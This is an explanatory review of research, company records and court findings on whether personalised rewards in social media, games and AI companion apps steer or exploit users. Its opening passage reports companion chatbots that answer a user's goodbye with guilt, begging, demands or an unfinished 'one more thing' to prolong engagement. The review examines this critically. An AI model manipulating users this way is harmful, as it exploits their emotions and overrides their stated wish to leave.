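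De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a character before saying it was leaving, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None did on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. The researchers interpret this as deliberate exploitation by the apps. The contrast with Flourish fits that interpretation, but the replies alone can't show whether a company planned them. Some of the apps host millions of characters, and some of the appeals may come from characters written to be possessive.

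To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six scripted replies. Participants could then close the chat or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
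| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The headline figure, that manipulative replies to a goodbye increase engagement by up to 14 times, is closest to the result for the number of messages sent. Time spent chatting rose about sixfold at most, or by 82 seconds. This is still a large effect for a single sentence, and enjoyment doesn't explain it. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 compared with a neutral farewell, but left expected enjoyment unchanged. Among people in the first experiment who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were plainly being polite.

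This is good evidence for steering. It is also some evidence for exploitation, since people stayed after saying they would leave and did not expect to enjoy it. However, they lost a minute or two, had already set aside time for a paid study, and said goodbye because the researchers had prompted them to. The effect required almost no adaptation, since everyone in a group received the same sentence and only its timing depended on the user. The trick worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

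Users may not put up with these replies for long. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing reply raised this rating from 46 to 74 out of 100, but the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, did not raise it. If real users react the same way, a company that tracks only cancellations will remove the crude appeals and keep the most effective one.

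### Benefits and harms to users

Many people value these conversations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93% of participants agreed that they enjoyed taking part, and relationship-seeking models left them in a slightly better mood after each conversation than relationship-avoiding ones. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. An app that people use for comfort may be worth their time even if it changes nothing else in their lives.

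After four weeks, relationship-seeking models had made no difference to emotional health, with a confidence interval of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who had discussed their own problems every day were slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had argued about politics. In a comparison that wasn't randomised, they were no worse off than people who had a single conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful.

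Some regular users of AI companions describe more serious distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes some of them, including a woman who told her companion that it no longer seemed "as invested in our relationship". Others repeatedly turned to the software for reassurance. One felt sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

That last remark could describe a harm, if the companion made it easier to neglect other people, or a benefit, if it was the only comfort available to someone who was already alone. It is hard to tell which from the trials, because few of their participants regularly used AI for companionship. Only 4% of Kirk and colleagues' participants had been using it every day for companionship or emotional support, and 71.5% of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion chatbot.

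## Usage records, company documents and legal findings

The chatbot trials lasted about a month at most, whereas records from real platforms cover years of behaviour that researchers did not prompt. But nobody assigned the rewards in these records at random, so it is harder to establish cause and effect.

### Likes and the time between posts

Most of this research is about posting, because each public post has a time and a number of likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers wanted to know whether people post again sooner when their recent posts have received many likes.

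Their model comes from research on how fast animals press a lever for food. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would have brought. In its simplest form, the theory sets the cost of effort at C/τ and the cost of waiting at R̄τ. Here τ is the time between posts, C is how much the effort matters to the person, and R̄ is their average reward per day. The total cost is lowest when

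τ = √(C/R̄)

If C is 16 and a user's average reward is 1 a day, the best gap between posts is 4 days. If the average reward rises to 4 a day, the best gap falls to 2 days. Real users don't know their average reward in advance, so the model estimates it from experience and adjusts the gap after each post by a prediction error, much like the learning rule in the first section.

Lindström and colleagues compared this learning model with one in which people post at a steady average rate, however many likes they get. The learning model better described about 70% of the Instagram users. Their gaps between posts were about 18%, or eight hours, shorter when the model's estimate of their reward rate was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

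The researchers also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes (humorous captioned images) for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled the likes, which appeared to come from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This supports the steering claim, since changing the rewards changed behaviour. It doesn't test the personalisation claim, because the number of likes was random and didn't depend on what the participant did.

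Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly address whether heavy use is addictive. Instagram users with more followers seemed to value each additional like less, which is some evidence against a growing appetite for likes. But this result compares different people, so it provides little evidence about how one person changes over the years.

### What a good fit shows

A model can fit people's posting better than a steady rate does and still be wrong, because posting rates vary as people go on holiday, change jobs or lose interest in a topic. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, of seven models, using posts by 2,696 people on Twitter (now X). The models that fitted best combined reward learning with habit, which here means keeping to one's recent posting pace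 regardless of likes. They also fitted better than the 2021 model.

Turner and colleagues then used each model to simulate users and looked at how soon a user posted again after a post that got more likes than the user's recent posts. In the table, a negative number means the next post came sooner.

| Users | Effect of a better-than-expected post on the next gap |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no reward learning | About 0 |
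| Simulated, reward learning and habit | −0.011 to −0.016 |
| Real | −0.031 |
| Simulated, reward learning only | −0.041 to −0.050 |

The real users' behaviour is strong evidence against the models without reward learning. But their response to likes was two to three times as strong as in the best models, so even those models are incomplete. Turner and colleagues suggest that the real learning process is more complex than the one they modelled.

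Likes and posting speed could also rise together because something else causes both. Suppose a woman spends two weeks in Japan and posts pictures every day, and they get more likes than her usual pictures of her kitchen. The trip caused both the faster posting and the extra likes. Lindström and colleagues used a test called Granger causality, which checks whether past likes improve a prediction of the next gap between posts beyond what past gaps alone can predict. In this example they probably would, because a well-liked travel picture is a sign that more travel pictures are coming. Turner and colleagues mention that the platform may also show frequent posters to more people, in which case posting quickly would bring likes, as well as the other way round. The experiment with memes is therefore better evidence of cause and effect than the million posts.

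The review *Signatures of Reinforcement Learning in Natural Behavior* (2025) discusses several studies of this kind and proposes that researchers can define the states, actions and rewards of learning theory for everyday life. A "signature" is a pattern that reward learning would leave, but other processes might leave it too. Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins point out in *What do RL models measure?* that "reinforcement learning" means different things in neuroscience, machine learning and psychology. Lindström and colleagues accept that finding reinforcement learning in the timing of posts does not tell us what dopamine cells were doing.

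More fundamentally, these models do not let a person's wants change over time. They assume that likes are rewarding and describe how people pursue them. A good fit therefore suggests that people's expectations change as they learn how often posting brings likes. To address the changed-utility claim, researchers could let the value of a like vary over a user's history and check whether this improved the fit. The Japan problem would remain, but they would be measuring the quantity the claim is about.

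The evidence on habit is also limited. People who posted more often had a higher "habit weight" in the winning model, but the relationship accounts for only about 1% of the variation between users. A steady pace is a weak sign of habit as the devaluation test defines it, because someone who posts every Sunday for enjoyment would look the same as someone who no longer enjoys it but posts anyway. As for harm, Turner and colleagues found no significant relationship between users' well-being and either how they learned from likes or how habitual they were. They measured well-being with a questionnaire about happiness, which could have missed a link with distress.

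### Young people and likes

da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the 2021 model to 16,613 Instagram users. The learning rate, which measures how strongly people adjust their posting to likes, was 44% higher among users aged about 13 to 19 than among users in their thirties. This sounds like a large difference, but individual estimates varied so widely that the two groups overlapped almost completely (the difference was 0.08 standard deviations). If both groups' estimates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

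The model also estimates individuals' learning rates poorly. When the researchers simulated users with known learning rates and estimated those rates from the simulated posts, the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.18. Differences between large groups can still be detected because the errors average out. But Lindström and colleagues had suggested tailoring help to a person's estimated learning style, such as making posting harder for someone who finds it too easy, and this would require much better estimates. A platform that records every tap and pause might be able to make them, for good or bad purposes.

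The Instagram data date from 2014 and 2015, before the company began ranking its main feed by algorithm in 2016. They are better evidence of how young people respond to approval from others than of how they respond to software that decides who sees their posts.

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues had 92 adolescents and 102 adults post memes. Each meme earned 28 to 34 likes during the first seven minutes and 6 to 18 during the next seven. When the likes fell, adolescents' mood dropped by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and adults' by about 3. Everyone received more likes in the first half, so boredom with the task could explain part of the drop, and adolescents may have got bored sooner than adults.

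The fall in likes did not affect adolescents' posting speed any differently from adults' (p = 0.87). The experiment therefore supports the idea that likes affect young people's feelings more than adults', but not that likes affect their behaviour more. The effect on feelings may matter more to the exploitation claim than the effect on behaviour.

### Approval and outrage

Likes could change what people post, as well as when. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers used a program trained on 26,000 labelled examples to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage.

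When the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted overall and how well their other tweets did. Brady and colleagues call the effect small but argue that it could add up across a network or over time. But likes and shares would have to keep growing for one person to change much. Going from 5 likes to 160 takes five doublings, and if each had the same effect, outrage would rise by 10 to 16%. People who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback.

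The researchers then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more often as the task went on. But the largest difference appeared before anyone received any likes. About 83% of first choices were outraged after a feed of mostly outraged tweets, compared with about 37% after a neutral feed.

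A recommender controls what people see much more directly than how many likes they get. A feed that shows users a lot of outrage could change how they post, without any reward, by giving them a false idea of what is normal. However, the researchers had told participants to work out what their network liked and given them an incentive to collect likes. The results therefore show that people can learn what an audience approves of, but don't show that they come to feel more outraged.

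Expression and feeling can differ in ordinary use too. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, by Brady, Luo and colleagues, surveyed Twitter users and found that readers saw more outrage in tweets than the writers reported feeling. A user who has learned to write angrier posts may have changed their style but not their views.

### Who decides how many likes a post gets

In all these records, the likes came mostly from other users. A friend who likes a picture is not choosing a reward to keep the poster on the app, whereas in the laboratory experiments a program decided when each reward would arrive.

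The software still has some control because, as Brady and colleagues point out, the feed's algorithm determines how many people see a post, and so how much feedback it can get. Suppose 5% of those who see an outraged tweet like it. The tweet gets 5 likes if the platform shows it to 100 people, and 10 if the platform shows it to 200. Showing it to more people doubles the writer's reward without changing anyone's opinion of the tweet. By the estimate above, the writer would then express 2 to 3% more outrage the next day.

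This can happen without any plan to influence the writer, if the algorithm shows outraged tweets to more people because readers respond to them. A system designed to exploit the writer would have to choose audiences for their effect on the writer's later activity, such as by showing a lapsed user's next post to unusually many people. To distinguish this from ordinary popularity, an investigator would need to know not only the number of likes but also how many people saw each post and why the algorithm showed it to them. Usually only the platform has that information.

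### Slot machines, loot boxes and personal offers

Gambling machines and some video games, by contrast, have the advantage that their rule for giving rewards can be known exactly, and it is often the same for everyone. A loot box is a virtual package in a game that contains a random item, and players often pay for it. Apple requires games in its App Store to publish the odds of getting each type of item from a loot box.

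A fixed reward schedule can lead players to spend very different amounts, even if they all want an item equally and the game treats them identically. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing a certain sword, and every player keeps buying until the sword appears, the average player spends $200. But 37% of players will still be without it after 100 boxes (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 5% after 300 boxes, when they have spent $600.

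In this example, a company's records would show a small group of very heavy spenders, but those players were only unlucky. Such a group is therefore not enough to show that the software found and exploited vulnerable people. Real players also differ in money, impulsiveness and how much they want swords, so we should expect unequal spending even in a game with no personalisation. Likewise, we should expect some people to use a feed much more than others even if it isn't personalised.

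Software could personalise the schedule by offering a half-price box just as a player is about to give up. In 2017 the games company Activision obtained a US patent on a similar system, which would choose opponents or teammates to encourage purchases. For example, it might match a novice with an expert who uses a weapon that the novice might like to buy. Activision said that it had not used the system in any game. The patent is evidence that someone in the company had thought of the idea, but not that it works.

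Online casinos and bookmakers can personalise rewards by sending free bets or bonuses to individual customers. Comparing customers who receive many offers with those who receive few would be misleading, because a company has good reason to send the most offers to those who already gamble the most. A fair test would randomly assign customers to receive offers timed by an algorithm or offers of the same total value on a fixed calendar. If the group with algorithm-timed offers lost more money, the timing would be responsible. The test should also count customers who had tried to stop gambling, since using an offer to bring them back is close to the clearest case of exploitation.

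### What companies' documents show

Companies know which rewards they gave to whom, what they tested and what they hoped to achieve. Lawsuits in the United States have made some of this public. Evidence that a company tried to make an app hard to leave does not show that it succeeded, and an app can be hard to leave without the company intending it.

Most of the company documents described in news reports concern the companies' aims. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), lawyers in Los Angeles showed jurors a Meta document with the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The News International's *'Addictive by design'* reports that testimony from experts and executives suggested Meta prioritised young users because they were more likely to stay on the platform for years. Most companies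 want such customers, but many "tweens" are younger than 13, Instagram's minimum age.

According to another Meta document, eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. This is evidence that the company knew children below the minimum age were using the app and kept coming back. It is much weaker evidence about why they returned. Instagram's design may have drawn them back, or their friends may have been on Instagram and not on the other apps.

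Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that internal documents showed the company knew of users under 13. He said he had always wished for faster progress in identifying them, but that the company had eventually got to the right place. The head of Instagram called extreme use "problematic" but denied that it was evidence of addiction.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an internal experiment that tested Facebook's effects more directly by having people stop using it. According to a filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms, made public in November 2025, people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts accuse Meta of burying the result. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed.

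Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit, and people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But the result is in the same direction as that of the Facebook deactivation experiment described earlier. Neither study can isolate the effect of personalised rewards.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A lawsuit by a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley or K.G.M. was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed the apps for her depression, body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in her appearance) and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

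In March 2026, after a seven-week trial, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that jurors decided the companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused the plaintiff substantial harm. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. They added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

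The News International reports that the jury found the platforms were "intentionally built to be addictive". The plaintiff's side had argued this, but it is not among the findings that Duffy lists, and negligence does not require it. The punitive damages don't show that the jury found it, because malice under Californian law can mean either intending to hurt people or knowingly disregarding their safety.

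The verdict also differs from an experimental result because a civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, for one person, on the evidence the two sides choose to present. In California, a defendant can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even when there were other causes. The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teenage mental health "is profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Jurors could therefore have agreed with much of that reply and still found that Instagram contributed substantially to the harm in this case.

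The jury also did not have to separate personalised rewards from the rest of the product. The plaintiff's lawyers criticised infinite scrolling, videos that play automatically, beauty filters, notifications and recommendation algorithms. Infinite scrolling and automatic play work the same way for every user, and a beauty filter doesn't need data about a person's past behaviour. If these features together harmed the plaintiff, a feed without personalisation might have harmed her too. The verdict is therefore some evidence for the exploitation claim in one person's case, but very little for the personalisation claim.

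Both companies disputed that their platforms could be addictive, and pointed to parental controls and restrictions on what teenagers can see. Google added that the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. That distinction seems less important here than it may be in law, because YouTube also recommends videos based on what each person has watched.

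A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and then YouTube appealed in July 2026 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so a higher court could still reverse the verdict. The verdict does not decide the other lawsuits, though it may influence settlements.

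A much larger award against Meta in the same week, $375 million in New Mexico, is less relevant. The state's attorney general had argued that Meta's platforms enabled adults to prey on children, and the jury found that the company had failed to protect children and had broken consumer protection law. A platform could do this harm even if its feed were not compelling.

### The European Commission's proceedings

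The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from addictive design. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to examine a risk properly, even if nobody has proved that a particular user was harmed.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, both partly over designs that might encourage compulsive use. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, automatic play, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can respond, and is not a final ruling. The Commission cited personalisation as one of several problematic features, so its finding, like the Los Angeles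 verdict, does not separate their effects.

In an earlier case about explicit rewards, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. That ended the case without a ruling on whether the points had made anyone use the app compulsively, or whether people kept watching as much after the points ended.

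## Brain imaging and the diagnosis of addiction

If months of personalised rewards change what a person wants, they must also change her brain. Learning a phone number changes the brain too, so a difference between the brains of heavy and light users need not mean that anything has gone wrong. Brain scans could support the changed-utility claim if they showed that earlier rewards had changed how people respond to later ones. To show this, researchers would have to scan the same people before and after the rewards, and compare them with people who had received different rewards.

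Researchers mainly use two kinds of scan. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which increases where brain cells become more active, but it doesn't detect dopamine. Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, and with a suitable tracer it can measure parts of the dopamine system.

### Videos picked for the viewer

In 2021, Su, Zhou, Gong and colleagues used fMRI to compare brain activity while people watched personalised and general videos. According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, they scanned 30 TikTok users with an average age of 23.7. Participants watched unfamiliar videos, some that TikTok had recommended to their own accounts and others that it recommends to new users.

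The personalised videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a group of regions that becomes active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. They also produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine cells.

Each person watched both kinds of video, so the videos very probably caused the difference in activity. But the study only measured how people responded to two kinds of content on one day. A football fan would probably also respond more to a good match than to a cookery programme, and this would not show that football had changed her reward system. A second paper by the same team analysed the connections between brain regions in the same 30 people, so it isn't an independent replication.

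*Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* describes a similar experiment that compared clips TikTok's algorithm had picked for each person with random clips. The picked clips activated two regions that the researchers were studying for their role in motivation. However, the random clips activated similar regions, so much of the response may come from watching any short videos.

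In a master's thesis, *TikTok and the Brain*, Enders (2026) varied how personalised people's feeds were across two visits and measured their decision-making. The results depended in a complicated way on how much each person had used TikTok before. Such patterns can easily arise by chance, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the results.

### Dopamine and messaging apps

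Westbrook, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Striatal dopamine synthesis capacity reflects smartphone social activity*, measured dopamine more directly, using PET to estimate how readily the brains of 22 healthy adults made it. They also recorded how each person used their phone for about a month. People who devoted a larger share of their taps and swipes to social apps had a lower capacity to make dopamine in the posterior putamen, a region involved in movement and habit. Total phone use showed no clear relationship with this capacity (p = 0.32).

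The result is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.75 after adjustment for the other measures of phone use. This is surprisingly strong, and relationships detected in small samples tend to be exaggerated. *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity* reports a PET study of 94 people that looked for links between the same capacity and working memory, impulsivity and blinking. Earlier research had suggested all three links, but this larger study found none.

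Even if the correlation is real, its cause is unknown. Heavy use of social apps might reduce the capacity to make dopamine, people with a low capacity might seek more contact with friends, or something else might affect both. Westbrook and colleagues also mention a study in which people with gambling addiction had a higher capacity than others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy use of social apps resembled gambling addiction. Their own study provides little evidence about personalisation, because its "social" apps included chat and messaging apps, where friends write the messages and no recommender has to choose them.

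Scanning people before and after they start using drugs can help show whether a difference in dopamine came before the drug use. PET requires injecting a radioactive tracer, which restricts its use in young people. UPMC (2026), a hospital group in Pittsburgh, describes a study that instead used repeated scans of brain iron as an indirect measure of dopamine, starting before participants had used any drugs. University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Lower Dopamine May Drive Teen Substance Use that Fades with Age* reports that adolescents whose drug use peaked early and then declined had lower dopamine levels than the other groups. Their levels rose as they grew older and used drugs less. A single scan might have led us to conclude that drugs had lowered their dopamine, when the low level may have come first. The study did not measure social media use.

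### Adolescents scanned over three years

For *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media*, Maza, Fox and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 169 pupils from three schools in North Carolina up to three times, a year apart, starting at about age 12. In the scanner, a cue showed participants whether pressing a button quickly could earn them a happy face, spare them an angry face or make no difference. The researchers measured brain activity as participants anticipated the result.

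At the start, participants also reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Maza and colleagues call the 56 who checked more than 15 times a day in total "habitual", and compare them with 79 who checked each app less than once a day. "Habitual" here means only "frequent", since nobody gave these adolescents a devaluation test.

| Brain region | Initial difference (frequent minus infrequent checkers) | Yearly change, frequent checkers | Yearly change, infrequent checkers |
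|---|---|---|---|
| Left amygdala, posterior insula and ventral striatum | −0.22 | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| Right amygdala | −0.19 | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| Right anterior insula | −0.23 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | −0.29 | +0.19 | −0.10 |

In the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, frequent checkers started with a weaker response that grew over the years, while infrequent checkers started with a stronger one that shrank. The pattern did not differ significantly between happy and angry faces, so frequent checkers may have become more sensitive to other people's reactions in general, rather than to rewards in particular.

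The groups already differed at the first scan, so Maza and colleagues say they cannot tell whether checking had changed the brain or an existing difference had led some children to check more. Children who check their apps that often at 12 probably also differ in their friendships, their parents' rules and their stage of puberty. The size of the changes may also be exaggerated, because the researchers searched the whole brain for places where the change depended on checking, then measured the change in those same places.

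The Winston Center, the team's own research centre, says in *The brains of teens who frequently check social media become increasingly sensitive* that the greater sensitivity is "not necessarily good or bad". It might lead to compulsive checking or help teenagers manage their online friendships. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of research on adolescents, reports that other studies of screen use found no effect on how brain activity is organised.

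If rewards usually created a growing appetite, we might expect heavy users to spend more time on social media each year. *Longitudinal associations between social media use, mental well-being and structural brain development* describes a study of 189 people aged 10 to 25, with three yearly assessments. The time individuals spent on social media was stable among both heavy and light users. This is some evidence against a growing appetite, although the heavy users' appetite could have grown before the study began, or they could have run out of free time.

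Larger samples don't by themselves establish cause and effect. PsyPost's *More time spent on social media* reports that, among 7,614 children aged 10 to 13, those who said they spent more time on social media had a thinner cerebral cortex. This finding is a difference in brain structure between children. It doesn't show that social media caused the difference or that the children's response to rewards had changed.

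### What a "dopamine hit" proves

Reward regions of the brain respond to social media. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* mentions two experiments in which both giving and receiving likes on a simulated feed activated the ventral striatum. Some writers infer addiction from this kind of result. *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* says that personalised videos activate reward areas and dopamine pathways, and that this leads to addiction. *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'* says that long-term activation of the ventral tegmental area can create a desire for short videos. Scanning 30 people once does not establish either conclusion.

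Activity in a reward region does not show that someone is addicted, even though addiction involves such activity. Suppose that 5% of an app's users are addicted, and that a good clip activates the region in 90% of addicted users and 80% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 45 addicted people and 760 others will show the response. Someone who shows it therefore has a 45/805, or 5.6%, chance of being addicted, barely higher than the 5% chance before the scan.

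It is also unclear whether addiction should make the response stronger or weaker. Maza and colleagues describe one theory in which a stronger response drives people to seek rewards, and another in which people seek more rewards because their response has become weaker. *Social media and smartphone use are associated with blunted striatal reward response*, a preprint about 29 adolescents aged 13 to 15, links heavier use with a weaker response. If both stronger and weaker responses count as evidence of addiction, almost any difference between heavy and light users would seem to confirm it.

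The phrase "dopamine hit" adds to the confusion by making a social media like seem like a dose of a drug. Food or a compliment can also cause a burst of dopamine, which shows at most that something was better than expected. It doesn't show that the next burst will be larger or that the person will want the reward more next year.

Lasting changes in the dopamine system look quite different. *Multimodal neuroimaging of alcohol use* reports that people with alcohol use disorder have about 20% fewer available dopamine receptors of one type than other people. They also release much less dopamine when given amphetamine. However, one study found no difference between recently detoxified patients and other people in the capacity to make dopamine, which Westbrook and colleagues measured.

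"Low dopamine" can therefore mean several things. *Dopamine Synthesis Capacity is Associated with D2/3 Receptor Binding* found that, in 40 healthy adults, the capacity to make dopamine was related to receptor availability but not to how much dopamine they released. Even for drugs, researchers still debate whether repeated exposure increases the dopamine response, according to *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*.

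PET can detect dopamine release while a person performs a task, as Hanania, Bevington and colleagues (2025) explain in *A generalized framework for in vivo detection of dopamine release*. Researchers could therefore compare dopamine release while people use a personalised feed and a general one, and repeat the measurement after months of use. No such study seems to have been published.

### Working for time on TikTok

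Researchers can also test whether heavy users behave like people with an established addiction. In a 2026 preprint, *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues measured how hard people would work for time on TikTok. In each round, participants could click a mouse rapidly for several seconds to earn between two and five points, or decline and receive one point. More points supposedly meant more time on TikTok and less time reading magazines.

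The researchers modelled the probability that a person would accept an offer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + SV))

SV is the subjective value of the offer, which rises with the reward and falls with the effort. The other term, α, is the person's general readiness to accept, which the researchers treat as a measure of wanting. If SV is 0, a person with an α of 0 accepts half the time, and a person with an α of 1 accepts 73% of the time.

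In the first experiment, 95 adults aged 18 to 27 worked for access to TikTok on one day and Netflix on another. Their wanting did not clearly differ between the two, but they liked TikTok less. This experiment does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because Netflix also personalises its recommendations and participants had to stay with one programme.

The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Those who agreed did not show clearly more wanting, but they liked TikTok more. This doesn't fit Berridge and Robinson's theory of wanting without liking. These people may use TikTok heavily in part because they enjoy it.

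Participants also worked for a worse version of TikTok, in black and white and without sound. They found it much less pleasant, but their α hardly changed, whether or not they felt addicted. Gunschera and colleagues emphasise that participants who felt addicted were no less sensitive to the change than the others. But if α hardly changed in either group, either everyone was acting out of habit or α is a poor measure of how much people want TikTok. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would also weaken the study's other findings about wanting.

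The evidence against a difference in wanting was weak. In the comparison of TikTok and Netflix, the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the comparison of addicted and non-addicted users, they were only about one and a half times as likely. The experiments also did not test how people react to cues such as notifications. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that heavy TikTok use closely resembles drug addiction, but they don't rule it out.

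### Gaming disorder and its missing counterpart

Doctors diagnose addiction from behaviour and its consequences, without a brain scan. Under the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, people with gaming disorder have impaired control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continue despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life, and normally lasts at least 12 months. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026, *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*). The ICD-11 and the DSM-5-TR both recognise gambling disorder.

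Neither manual includes a social media addiction. There is therefore no agreed definition, and a researcher who reports how many people are addicted to social media has to choose one. The condition may still exist, since a manual may leave out a condition because there is not yet enough evidence for it.

A diagnosis of gaming disorder also would not show that personalised rewards had caused the disorder, since the definition includes no criteria about how a game works. The claim that these rewards exploit people does not require a diagnosis, because people can be worse off by their own standard without being ill.

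### Why prevalence estimates differ

Eken and colleagues report estimates of internet gaming disorder ranging from 1% to 10%, depending on the population and the criteria. They put problematic internet use, a broader category, at 6 to 7% of the world's population. Most surveys use questionnaires instead of interviews with a clinician, and a questionnaire that wrongly counts even a small share of healthy people can greatly inflate the estimate of a rare condition.

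Suppose that 20 people in a group of 1,000 have a disorder. A questionnaire with a lenient cut-off identifies 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 people, or 49. The estimated prevalence is therefore 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the people flagged do not have the disorder. A stricter cut-off might identify only 14 of the 20 but wrongly flag just 1% of the others, or about 10. The estimate would then fall to 2.4% without any change in people's behaviour.

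The most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. Its questions cover six supposed components of addiction: thinking about the activity a lot, using it to improve one's mood, needing more of it, feeling bad without it, conflict with other parts of life, and failed attempts to cut down. Gunschera and colleagues found no relationship between scores on this scale and any of their measures of wanting or habit.

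### Habit, distress or illness

Critics object that such questionnaires can make ordinary enthusiasm or habit look like illness. A woman who loves singing in a choir might often think about it, sing to cheer herself up, start going to more rehearsals and miss them in the summer. She might score highly on four of the six components, but if singing causes no conflict and she has never wanted to stop, it would be strange to call her addicted. Someone who opens Instagram whenever she waits for a bus may likewise have a strong habit without being ill.

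The other two components are the main reasons to take the problem seriously. Eken and colleagues write that "being unable to stop despite knowing one should not" is common in clinical practice, and they argue that behavioural and drug addictions share some of their biology. The claim about biology is weaker, given the brain evidence so far, but impaired control can be a serious problem whatever its biology. Gunschera and colleagues agree that the distress is real and deserves help, and doubt only that addiction is the right explanation.

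The explanation matters for treatment. If the cause is a habit, moving the phone out of the bedroom might be enough, while someone who uses an app to escape from depression may need treatment for depression. Gunschera and colleagues warn that treatments based on abstinence might not work if the problem isn't an addiction. That is possible, but a treatment can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, so only trials can settle this.

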